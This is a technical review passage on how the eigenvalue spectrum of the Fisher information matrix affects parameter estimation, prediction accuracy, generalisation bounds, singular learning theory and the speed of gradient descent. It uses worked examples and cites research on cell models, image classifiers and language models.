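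## Why predictions can be accurate when parameters are not

Predictions can be accurate even when the weights are poorly determined. The outputs hardly depend on a weak direction, so a large error along it may affect predictions no more than a small error along a strong one. For inputs like those in the training data, the larger error and the weaker dependence cancel exactly.

### The eigenvalue drops out

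Take squared error with noise of variance 1, and an estimate that attains the Cramér–Rao bound. Its error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has variance 1/(nλ). An error of size t in that direction shifts the predictions by λt² in mean square, so on average the direction adds

λ × 1/(nλ) = 1/n

to the variance of the predictions, whatever λ is. A null direction adds nothing, because the outputs do not change along it. With k non-zero eigenvalues the total is k/n. For cross-entropy, the same calculation gives an average KL divergence of k/(2n) between the true and the fitted output distributions, to second order.

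In the two-weight regression with 10,000 observations, the estimate of w1 has variance 0.000001 and the estimate of w2 has variance 0.01. Multiplying each variance by its eigenvalue, 100 for w1 and 0.01 for w2, gives that weight's contribution to the prediction error. The contribution is 0.0001 for both weights, even though the standard error of w2 is a hundred times larger.

The accuracy of these predictions depends on the test inputs resembling the training inputs. If we apply the fitted model to new inputs for which x2 has a mean square of 1 instead of 0.01, the curvature along w2 is 1 on those inputs. The variance of w2 is still 0.01, because the training data have not changed, but its contribution to the prediction variance rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. In general, if F′ is the Fisher matrix for the test inputs, the prediction variance is the trace of F′F⁻¹, divided by n.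 If a direction has eigenvalue zero on the training inputs but not on the test inputs, the training data do not bound the prediction error.

### Cell models with unknown reaction rates

Models of living cells show the same effect. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 sloppy models, including one of how a type of rat cell responds to growth factors. That model has 48 parameters, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the 95% confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet nearly all the parameter sets that fitted the data gave the same prediction for the activity of ERK, a signalling protein, when a drug blocks one branch of the network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

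Measuring the parameters one by one would be a much harder way to get that prediction. Only 24 of them affect it, but Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that one would have to measure all 24 to within about 25% to match the precision of the fit. If 23 were measured that well and one was known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless, even though every parameter would be better known than after the fit. This was true for about 18 of the 24 possible choices of the poorly known parameter.

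Predictions can be accurate when parameters are not because errors in the parameters can cancel. In the version of the two-weight regression with tilted eigenvectors, both weights rise together along the strong direction. A fit to 10,000 observations leaves each weight with a standard error of 0.071, but the two errors are almost exactly opposite, so they nearly cancel in the predictions, whose variance is 0.0002. If separate measurements instead gave w1 exactly and w2 with the same standard error of 0.071, nothing would offset the error in w2, and the prediction variance would be 0.25, over a thousand times larger.

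Gutenkunst and colleagues make a weaker claim about parameters than Chis and colleagues attribute to them. They expect that fits will often, but not always, leave many parameters poorly constrained, and they accept that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would not give a sloppy spectrum. In their idealised fits, with 100 data points per parameter and 10% noise, most of the 17 models still had many parameters that were uncertain by more than 100%.

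They also put little trust in a prediction from the best-fitting parameters alone, and recommend computing it for many parameter sets that fit the data. The spread of the results shows whether the parameters are too uncertain for a reliable prediction, but not whether the model is wrong. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) shows that a new experiment can make an omitted mechanism important, and the model then fails to fit. A sloppy model can therefore predict the effect of a drug well and still fail for another intervention.

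### Effective dimension

The cancellation alone does not explain why large networks predict well. The classifier with 11 million weights could have 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues on its 50,000 training images. k/(2n) would then be 4.5, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. The quadratic approximation would fail long before k/(2n) got that large, but a network that predicts well clearly cannot be estimating all those directions freely.

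Weight decay reduces the cost. If α is the strength of the penalty (γ in the earlier example), each weight has a prior variance of 1/(nα), and the posterior variance along an eigenvector is 1/(n(λ + α)). The direction then adds only λ/(λ + α) times 1/n to the prediction variance. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension:

effective dimension = Σ λ/(λ + α).

The constant α is the curvature at which the data and the prior have equal influence. A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its λ is far above α, ½ if λ = α, and almost 0 if λ is far below α. In the two-weight regression with α = 0.01, the effective dimension is 1.5. If the prior stays fixed while n grows, α shrinks as 1/n and the data determine more directions.

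How much the effective dimension grows with more data depends on the shape of the spectrum. For example, a network might have a million weights and a largest eigenvalue 1,000 times α. If the spectrum is log-uniform, with 100 eigenvalues per factor of ten, the effective dimension is about 300, and ten times as much data raises it to about 400. If the spectrum follows a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/k, the effective dimension rises from about 6,900 to about 46,000. Ten times the data cuts the prediction variance by a factor of 7.5 for the log-uniform spectrum but only 1.5 for the power law.

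Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) argue in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* that effective dimension describes a network's complexity better than its number of weights. They report that it compares well with generalisation measures based on flatness or the size of the weights. They also use it to explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows.

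Effective dimension measures prediction error accurately only when the prior is reasonable. When the true w2 is 5, a penalty with α = 0.01 biases the estimate by 2.5, which adds 0.0625 to the mean squared prediction error. Without the penalty, w2 would have added 0.0001. The direction is as weak as before, but the penalty adds more error than it removes because the true weight is large.

*Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) estimates a similar quantity without computing eigenvalues, by training about 100 networks at each of roughly 15 training-set sizes and measuring how quickly the test loss falls as the set grows. For a quadratic loss and a normal prior centred on the minimum, this measure equals half the sum of the squares of the same fractions, λ/(λ + α). The estimate was 1.9% of the number of weights for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% for a recurrent text model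 with 13.5 million weights. For a small MNIST network it was 609, or 0.8%, with an uncertainty of 560, so some of these figures are rough.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory turns a fast-decaying spectrum into a guarantee about test error. It applies to networks whose weights come at random from a distribution Q, which one can choose after training, for instance a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. One must choose another distribution, P, without looking at the training data. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

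test error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))],

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q.

Suppose P has variance 1/ε in every direction. Along a weak direction, random changes hardly raise the training error, so Q can be as wide as P and the direction adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Along a strong direction Q has to be narrow, and the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the widths. For a version of the bound without the square root, the Q that minimises the bound has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 2(n − 1)λ + ε. The data and P contribute equally to this precision when λ = ε/(2(n − 1)), which is the threshold Yang and colleagues used to count about 2,500 directions. Their count is therefore the effective dimension with a sharp cut-off, with this threshold in place of α.

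Chen and colleagues give that version of the bound term by term. It adds three quantities and divides the total by 4(n − 1):

- a logarithm for each eigenvalue above the threshold
- 2/κ for all the eigenvalues below it, where κ is the rate at which their logarithm falls from one to the next
- ε times the squared distance between the trained weights and the centre of P

If each eigenvalue below the threshold is 1% smaller than the one before it, κ is about 0.01 and the whole tail adds 200, no matter how many million weights it covers.

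For predictions to be accurate when parameters are not, most of the non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix must be small, in addition to those that are exactly zero. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) bounds the gap between training and test loss by a sum over only the non-zero eigenvalues, so the bound does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. It is roughly r/n times a logarithm, where r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues and n is the number of training examples. But the rank bound allows r/n to be as large as 10 for a network with ten outputs, and a bound above 1 is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1.

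For a fully connected MNIST network with 600 hidden units, Yang and colleagues bounded the error rate at 0.32. A classical bound that grows with the number of weights would exceed 1, but 0.32 is still far above the actual error of such networks, about 2%. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) tries to tighten PAC-Bayes bounds by aligning the axes of the posterior Q with each layer's Hessian eigenvectors, which are either fixed at the trained weights or updated as Q changes.

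These bounds assume that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't apply when the input distribution changes. They also depend on how the weights are scaled, since rescaling a ReLU network can change its eigenvalues without changing its predictions. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on inputs without a sloppy spectrum generalised poorly. This fits the idea that fast eigenvalue decay helps generalisation, but such data may also be harder to learn for other reasons.

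### Different networks make similar predictions

Networks with different architectures do not share a set of weights, but one can compare their predictions on the same images. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* compares the predictions of 151,407 snapshots from training runs on CIFAR-10, which cover 2,296 combinations of architecture, optimiser, starting weights and other settings. Each snapshot is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, with nine probabilities for each of 50,000 images. The distance between two points is the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the predicted probabilities overlap less.

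A method related to principal component analysis then looks for a few coordinates that preserve these distances. It computes the eigenvalues of a centred matrix of distances, some of which can be negative, and keeps the largest in size. The share preserved, called explained stress, is

1 − √(sum of squares of the dropped eigenvalues / sum of squares of all of them).

Two dimensions keep about 71% by this measure and 50 keep 98%. On test images, three dimensions keep 63% and 50 keep 95%. A smaller experiment on the larger ImageNet image collection gave similar results.

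Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since all the networks start close to equal probabilities for every class and most end close to the correct labels. But they make a similar detour between the two instead of taking the shortest path, perhaps because they learn easy images first. Architecture affected the path most. A larger residual network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one, but faster.

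Mao and colleagues looked for the cause in linear regression, where they could calculate the paths. They assumed geometrically decaying input correlations and more weights than examples, and started many models from random weights. The number of dimensions the paths fill depends on how fast the input eigenvalues decay, how large the true weights are compared with the starting weights, and how long training lasts. When the true weights were more than about nine times as large as the starting weights, fewer than three dimensions captured 95% of the variance across a broad range of decay rates and training times. With large starting weights and slowly decaying input eigenvalues, the paths filled many dimensions.

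The linear models are relevant to deep networks because coordinates computed from linear networks alone preserved the distances among all the models almost as well as coordinates computed from the full set. Mao and colleagues place most of the earlier experiments in a regime where the inputs are very sloppy and training is short in comparison. The linear models suggest that networks in this regime end up alike partly because none of them has yet learned much along the weak directions. If so, their agreement does not show that those directions are useless.

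### Removing the weak components of a language model

A more direct test is to remove weak components from a trained network and see which abilities it loses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded each weight matrix's input activations and the gradients with respect to its outputs. They computed the gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, so the result approximates the Fisher matrix rather than the empirical Fisher.

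The approximation, K-FAC, combines activation and gradient correlations as described above. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each correlation matrix, defines a component of the weights, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates its curvature. Merullo and colleagues edited two weight matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They kept the highest-curvature components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

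| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting memorised historical quotes exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

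Depending on the test, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score in logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with a source text, 74–86% on questions answered from memory and 66–74% in maths. In one word problem, it wrote the same reasoning as before the edit but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies but barely changing for the largest cities of countries.

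General damage from editing the weights does not easily explain the loss of arithmetic. Another method, which searches for individual weights involved in recitation, made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the K-FAC edit did, but the model still scored 61.0% on the word problems and 27.2% on multistep arithmetic.

A weak direction can matter this much because the Fisher matrix is an average. In the two-weight regression, x2 could be 10 for one input in 10,000 and zero for all the others. Its mean square would still be 0.01, and so would the eigenvalue. If w2 is 5, setting it to zero raises the average loss by only 0.125 but raises the loss on the rare inputs by 1,250. Merullo and colleagues give a similar explanation for memorised text, though they write that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel" in the average. The contributions to a Fisher matrix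 are never negative, so averaging dilutes them but cannot cancel them.

The experiment does not isolate the weakest directions, because the removed components held up to 40% of the estimated curvature in the edited matrices, and removing them raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 19.0 to 22.8. Suppressing recitation may not require estimating curvature, since removing small singular values, which requires no gradients or training data, cut recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotes. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether arithmetic depends on memorised answers or on a precise mechanism that few inputs use.

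The same kind of edit improved an image classifier's performance. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could fit only by memorising them. Removing weak components from the network's first and last layers cut the share of these labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of mislabelled images it classified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

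## Singular points, where the Fisher matrix misjudges the loss

The results so far on estimates and predictions rely on a quadratic approximation, in which an error of size t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λt². If λ is zero, the approximation gives no increase, but the true loss may still grow as t⁴ or a higher power. The Fisher matrix at a single point does not determine whether the loss stays constant or how fast it grows. This problem arises in singular models, including neural networks, whose Fisher matrix is not invertible at some parameter values.

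### One matrix, different losses

Take the model

y = a·b·x + noise,

with noise of variance 1 and x of mean square 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²) and eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. Away from the origin, the zero eigenvalue comes from the rescaling symmetry between a and b. At the origin, both eigenvalues are zero.

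If y does not depend on x, the true product is 0 and the excess loss is a²b²/2. This loss is zero everywhere on both axes, but along the diagonal a = b it is t⁴/8 at distance t from the origin. Moving along both flat directions at once therefore raises the loss, which the Fisher matrix's quadratic approximation cannot reproduce. The matrix's rank also drops from 1 to 0 at the origin, so the constant-rank condition in Rothenberg's theorem fails there.

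If the true product is 1, the Fisher matrix at the origin is still zero, but the excess loss is ½(1 − ab)², which falls from the origin along a = b and rises along a = −b. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues −1 and 1, which both come entirely from the residual term.

### Slow estimates and slow training

The one-parameter θ² model from the discussion of Rothenberg's theorem shows how this slows estimation. Written as y = θ²x + noise, with a true θ of 0, the model has an excess loss of θ⁴/2 and a Fisher information of 4θ², which is zero at the true value. The estimated slope has a standard error of 1/√n, and the estimate of θ is the square root of that slope, or 0 if the slope is negative. The error in θ therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

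In about half of all data sets the estimate is exactly zero, so its distribution does not approach a bell curve however large n becomes. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* that this is typical of maximum likelihood at singular points. The lack of a bell curve also undermines standard criteria for choosing a model's size, such as AIC and BIC, because their derivations assume one.

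Using the Fisher information at the estimate does not solve the problem. Suppose n = 10,000 and the estimated slope is 0.01, one standard error above the truth. The estimate of θ is then 0.1, the Fisher information is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.05. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.198 and misses the true value. Intervals computed this way miss it in about 16% of data sets, instead of the intended 5%. Predictions are no worse, however, because their average excess loss is 1/(4n), half the 1/(2n) that an ordinary parameter would add.

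Training slows down too. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, θ changes at rate −2θ³, so

θ(t) = θ₀ / √(1 + 4θ₀²t).

Under gradient flow on the quartic loss ½θ⁴, θ takes about 25 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.1 and about 2,475 to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. On a quadratic loss ½λθ², each tenfold reduction in θ takes the same time, about 2.3/λ. The quartic loss eventually falls as 1/(32t²), whereas the quadratic loss falls exponentially.

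### Plateaus near redundant hidden units

Singular points can also delay training when the best solution lies elsewhere. Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, analyse a network with two hidden units and one output,

v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x),

where φ is an S-shaped activation function. If w₁ = w₂, the units are redundant and only the sum v = v₁ + v₂ matters. Let u = w₂ − w₁ be the difference between the units, z = (v₂ − v₁)/v the imbalance of their output weights, and w the average of w₁ and w₂, weighted by v₁ and v₂. For small u, the output is approximately

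vφ(w·x) + (v/8)(1 − z²)φ″(w·x)(u·x)².

The difference u enters only through its square, so at u = 0 the Fisher matrix has no curvature along u or z. The loss can still have curvature along u. Separating the units changes it by

−(v/8)(1 − z²)·uᵀQu,

where Q is the average of the error (label minus prediction) times φ″(w·x)xxᵀ. This curvature comes entirely from the residual term.

Training first brings v and w close to the best fit that one unit can achieve. What happens next depends on the eigenvalues of vQ, which in many cases are all negative, according to Amari and colleagues. When they are, and the two output weights have the same sign (|z| < 1), separating the units raises the loss, so training makes them identical. If the signs are opposite, separating the units lowers the loss. Once the units are identical, the average gradient is zero, and only the randomness of the training examples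 moves z. The loss stays on a plateau until one output weight changes sign and the units can separate.

When a single unit can represent the true function, there is nothing to escape from, but convergence is slow. The difference u shrinks at a rate proportional to |u|³, as θ did in the one-parameter model.

This trap mostly disappears in networks with two or more outputs, because the gradient along u is generally nonzero when the units are identical. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the units did not become alike, but a slightly milder plateau remained. Amari and colleagues attribute the plateau to saddle points with very small curvature. They say their results do not apply to ReLU.

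*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) gives a broader account of plateaus. In its experiments, networks of several architectures paused at a saddle where one unit could have computed the same function, then moved to a solution that needed two. Redundant units therefore seem to matter for plateaus even where the trap analysed in 2018 does not exist.

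### Watanabe's learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count of eigenvalues with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^ρ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where ρ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity and c is a constant. The literature writes λ for the coefficient, but here λ already means an eigenvalue. In a regular model with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so ρ = d/2 and m = 1.

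For the a·b model with a true product of 0, the condition is |ab| < s, where s = √(2ε). Consider the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. If |a| < s, every b qualifies, which gives an area of 4s. For larger |a|, b must satisfy |b| < s/|a|, which adds 4s·ln(1/s). The total is

4s(1 + ln(1/s)),

so ρ = ½ and m = 2, whereas a regular two-parameter model has ρ = 1. The table compares this with other losses on the same square. The last column gives the factor by which the area shrinks when ε falls from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

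| Excess loss | Positive Fisher eigenvalues at the origin | ρ | m | Area shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(a² + b²) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ½b² | 1 | ½ | 1 | 10 |
| ½a²b² | 0 | ½ | 2 | 7.1 |
| ½(a⁴ + b⁴) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 10 |
| ½a²b⁴ | 0 | ¼ | 1 | 3.1 |

The volumes in the last three rows show that the data constrain the parameters to different degrees, but counting nonzero eigenvalues misses this because the Fisher matrix is zero in all three. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2019) uses a similar count, defining a network's local dimension as the number of significant dimensions of its Fisher matrix. Half the rank equals ρ where the rank is constant near a solution that fits the true distribution, but the two differ where the rank changes, as at the origin here.

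Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that ρ, like the rank, stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates.

The coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it determines how much probability a region of weights receives. Averaging the likelihood of n examples over the prior in a region, and taking the negative logarithm, gives approximately

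n × (lowest loss in the region) + ρ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n.

A region with a lower value is more probable. With 10,000 examples, lowering ρ by ½ has the same effect as lowering the loss by 0.00046 per example. In a regular model, the second term is (d/2)·ln n, the usual BIC penalty for d parameters.

### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

Large networks have too many weights to compute V(ε) by integration, but random sampling can estimate how V(ε) scales with ε. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^ρ and we draw weights with probability proportional to e^(−N × excess loss) for some large N, the excess loss averages ρ/N. Multiplying that average by N gives ρ.

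Lau and colleagues use N = n/ln n and add a penalty that keeps the draws near the trained weights. They produce the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent on small batches. Their estimates matched the known coefficients of networks with up to 100 million weights and no activation functions. ResNet18, an image classifier, has no known values to check against, so only comparisons between training runs are meaningful. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

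The estimate can be biased even with perfect sampling. For the a·b model on the square, N times the average excess loss is 0.38 with 10,000 examples and 0.42 with a million, while the true coefficient is 0.5. The logarithm in V(ε) causes this error, which shrinks only as 1/ln N. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) therefore estimates ρ at several values of N and extrapolates to 1/ln N = 0. A larger N reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because the draws move less.

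SGLD adds its own errors. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) warns that SGLD's step size probably biases the result even in the long run, and that the convergence theorems assume conditions that neural networks typically do not meet. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates a local volume directly, which takes a few samples rather than many passes through the data.

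### Reading the order of flatness from the Fisher matrix

A Fisher matrix that is zero at a singular point can still reveal how flat the loss is by how it approaches zero. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, considers a straight path into a singular point. If the KL divergence at distance t is approximately c·t^(2k), then under certain conditions the Fisher information along the path is approximately

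2k²c·t^(2(k−1)).

On a plot of the logarithms of both quantities, the slope is 2(k − 1), which gives k. A direction of order k contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient. In the θ² model, c = ½ and k = 2, so the formula gives a Fisher information of 4θ². The slope is therefore 2, and the contribution to the learning coefficient is ¼. The second derivative of the loss θ⁴/2 is 6θ², which is 2θ² larger than the Fisher information because of the residual term.

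In a linear network with k = 2, Shirodkar measured a slope of 1.96 ± 0.07, which gives a contribution of 0.253, close to the exact value of 0.25. Measuring the slope also distinguishes a singular direction from a merely weak one, whose eigenvalue is small but levels off above zero.

The method is much less reliable where several directions degenerate together. Along the diagonal of the a·b model, the slope is 2, which suggests a contribution of ¼, but the learning coefficient at the origin is ½. The basic theorem excludes points like the origin, where the surfaces a = 0 and b = 0 cross. Shirodkar extends the theorem to such crossings by finding a separate order for each surface.

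The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix can be misleading even when the information along a chosen direction is not. In a mixture of two Gaussians that are close together, the Fisher information along the direction that merges them falls as the square of their separation. With weights of 0.35 and 0.65, however, the two smallest eigenvalues fell as the fourth and eighth powers of the separation. Several parameters have nearly the same effect when the Gaussians are this close, so no eigenvalue falls as the square of the separation.

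In all these measurements, the researcher sets the path by hand. During ordinary training, software often computes the empirical Fisher, which also shrinks with the residuals. In the θ² model with noise-free labels of zero, the empirical Fisher is proportional to θ⁶, because the squared residual contributes θ⁴. The slope is then 6, which gives k = 4 and a contribution of ⅛, half the correct value. Shirodkar warns that such a plot can be perfectly straight, so a good fit does not rule out this mistake.

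### A test in a billion-weight language model

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether the geometry of the loss reflects what the parts of a trained network do. It uses 154 checkpoints from the training of Pythia-1B and a task in which the model must close nested brackets. The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the fully connected blocks that process each token separately. The researchers removed or altered components' outputs and identified, without using any geometry, 26 that carry out the task. The final model closed 59.5% of brackets correctly when there were four bracket types.

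They then added random changes of relative size r to one component's weights at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, where the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. It also means that the measurements cannot show plateaus or saddles of the training loss, which depend on the labels. Averaged over random directions, the divergence is approximately

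r²A + r⁴B,

where A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix and B measures fourth-order changes. The researchers kept only changes that largely preserved the predictions, with a divergence of at most 0.02.

Within that region, curvature accounted for almost all of the measured divergence. At r = 0.025, the median gap between the divergence and its quadratic approximation was 0.04%. The estimate of the learning coefficient was therefore almost exactly half the effective dimension, the sum of λ/(λ + α) described earlier. At α = 10⁻⁴, the fourth-order correction was typically 0.032% of the estimate. As α fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the estimate kept growing, roughly as α^(−0.6), because the spectrum had no gap where it could level off. The number of constrained directions therefore depended on the chosen threshold.

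The standard SGLD estimator's draws moved individual weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it measured something else. Earlier SGLD estimates for large models may therefore partly reflect how the loss grows far from the trained weights. After accounting for A, B had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the standard SGLD estimate during training. B's correlation with the effect of removing a component was −0.24, so B did not indicate the component's importance.

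The Fisher traces fell by a median factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training. The ratio B/A peaked between steps 128 and 512 and then declined. After adjustment for loss, weight scale and training step, changes in a component's trace between consecutive checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's removal effect with the median over all components, so most of the relation reflects a trend across the whole model.

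A simpler measure, the curvature with respect to scaling a component's output, worked much better. It had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the removal effect, and once it was accounted for, the trace added almost nothing. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, ranking components by their estimated learning coefficients gave an order similar to ranking them by removal effect, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

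### Does the theory apply to gradient descent?

Watanabe's results describe Bayesian averages over weights, while training follows a single path. According to *My impression of singular learning theory*, there is no clear mechanism by which stochastic gradient descent would be drawn to singular points. The a·b model supports this concern. With a true product of 0, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it reaches the origin only if a and b start with equal magnitude. If it starts at a = 2 and b = 1, it ends at a = √3 and b = 0, where the positive eigenvalue is 3 and convergence is exponential.

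Gradient noise may bring the two processes closer together. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that any local steady state is effectively a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which weights training can reach. The result is only partial, because it assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with suitable settings and does not guarantee that training reaches a steady state.

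The theory also describes the limit of unlimited data, and a real dataset may be far too small to approach it. Suppose the excess loss is ½(10⁻⁶θ² + θ⁴). In the limit, ρ is ½, because the quadratic term dominates near θ = 0. But it dominates only when the excess loss is below about 10⁻¹², so with a million examples the model behaves as if ρ were ¼. The volume at the scale the data can resolve is more useful here than the exact coefficient. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory can fail even for Bayesian learning, and gives modular addition as an example.

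Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) raises the separate problem that a low learning coefficient does not imply a simple function. In the model y = (3.7 + θ²)x + noise, a true slope of 3.7 has a coefficient of ¼ and every larger slope has ½, although 3.7 is not an especially simple slope. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the estimator, replied in the comments that the coefficient measures how much it takes to refine a solution within a given model, not the simplicity of a function in general. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, but said it reduces that question to why their learning coefficients are low on such data.

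## How eigenvalues set the speed of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes the weights by −η times the gradient, where η is the step size. On a quadratic loss, the slope along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ times the distance to the minimum, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, the error along the eigenvector is

(1 − ηλ)^t

times its starting value. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. All directions share one step size, so η has to stay below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Above that limit, the weights overshoot along the strongest direction by more at every step.

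In the two-weight regression, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the limit on the step size η is 0.02. At η = 0.01, w1 reaches its minimum in one step, because 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. The error in w2 shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it takes about 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e (2.7). Even with the best step size, just under 0.02, this takes about 5,000 steps.

The same factor 1/λ appears in the Cramér–Rao bound. More data of the same kind makes w2 easier to estimate but does not change the eigenvalues of the averaged loss, so training still needs as many steps as before. Gradient descent never changes the component of the weights along a null direction.

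The limit on η is tighter for wider networks because λmax grows in proportion to the width. Karakida and colleagues use their formula for λmax to estimate the largest usable step size. In the earlier example, with width 1,000 and 2 million weights, setting κ₂ to 0.5 gives λmax = 1,000, so η must be below 0.002. Along a direction with the average eigenvalue, 0.01, the distance to the minimum then takes at least 50,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

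### Momentum and the square root of the condition number

Heavy-ball momentum, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1964, adds to each step a fraction μ of the previous step. The error e along an eigenvector then follows

e(t + 1) = (1 + μ − ηλ)·e(t) − μ·e(t − 1).

If the error changes by the same factor f at every step, then

f² − (1 + μ − ηλ)f + μ = 0.

The two solutions multiply to μ. When they are complex, they have the same size, √μ, so the error oscillates and shrinks by √μ per step *whatever λ is*. This happens when ηλ lies between (1 − √μ)² and (1 + √μ)². The best choice of η and μ puts the smallest eigenvalue at the lower end of this range and the largest at the upper end. Dividing one end by the other gives the condition number R, and solving for μ gives

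√μ = (√R − 1)/(√R + 1).

For R = 10,000, √μ is 99/101, and the error shrinks by a factor of e about every 50 steps.

In plain gradient descent, the slope along an eigenvector is proportional to its eigenvalue λ and sets the speed, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/λ. With momentum, the slope sets the acceleration, as it does for a ball rolling down a valley, so the time to cover that distance from rest is proportional to 1/√λ.

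The figure of 50 is a long-run rate. Starting from rest, the error in w2 takes about 107 steps to fall by the first factor of e, while the error in w1 first grows to about 37 times its initial size. On a real loss, this growth could carry the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds. The best setting also depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which nobody can measure in a large network. With the common choice μ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the weak direction needs about 1,000 steps, because momentum then mostly just multiplies the step size along it by ten. Preconditioning is a more direct remedy because it gives each direction its own step size.

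### From weights to residuals

A network's loss is not quadratic in its weights, but for squared error one can follow the outputs instead. Let r be the list of residuals on the training set, J the table of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, and the loss L half the sum of the squared residuals. The gradient is Jᵀr. One step therefore changes the weights by −ηJᵀr and the outputs, to first order, by −ηJJᵀr. The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, whose entries are the inner products of the output gradients at pairs of training examples. If K stays fixed,

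r(t) = (I − ηK)^t r(0).

This is exact for linear regression, where Mao and colleagues use it to calculate training paths. Each eigenvector of K defines a mode, which is a pattern of residuals across the examples. At each step, a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ. For η up to 1/λmax, the mode with the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, shrinks most slowly, so every mode shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηλmin)^t.

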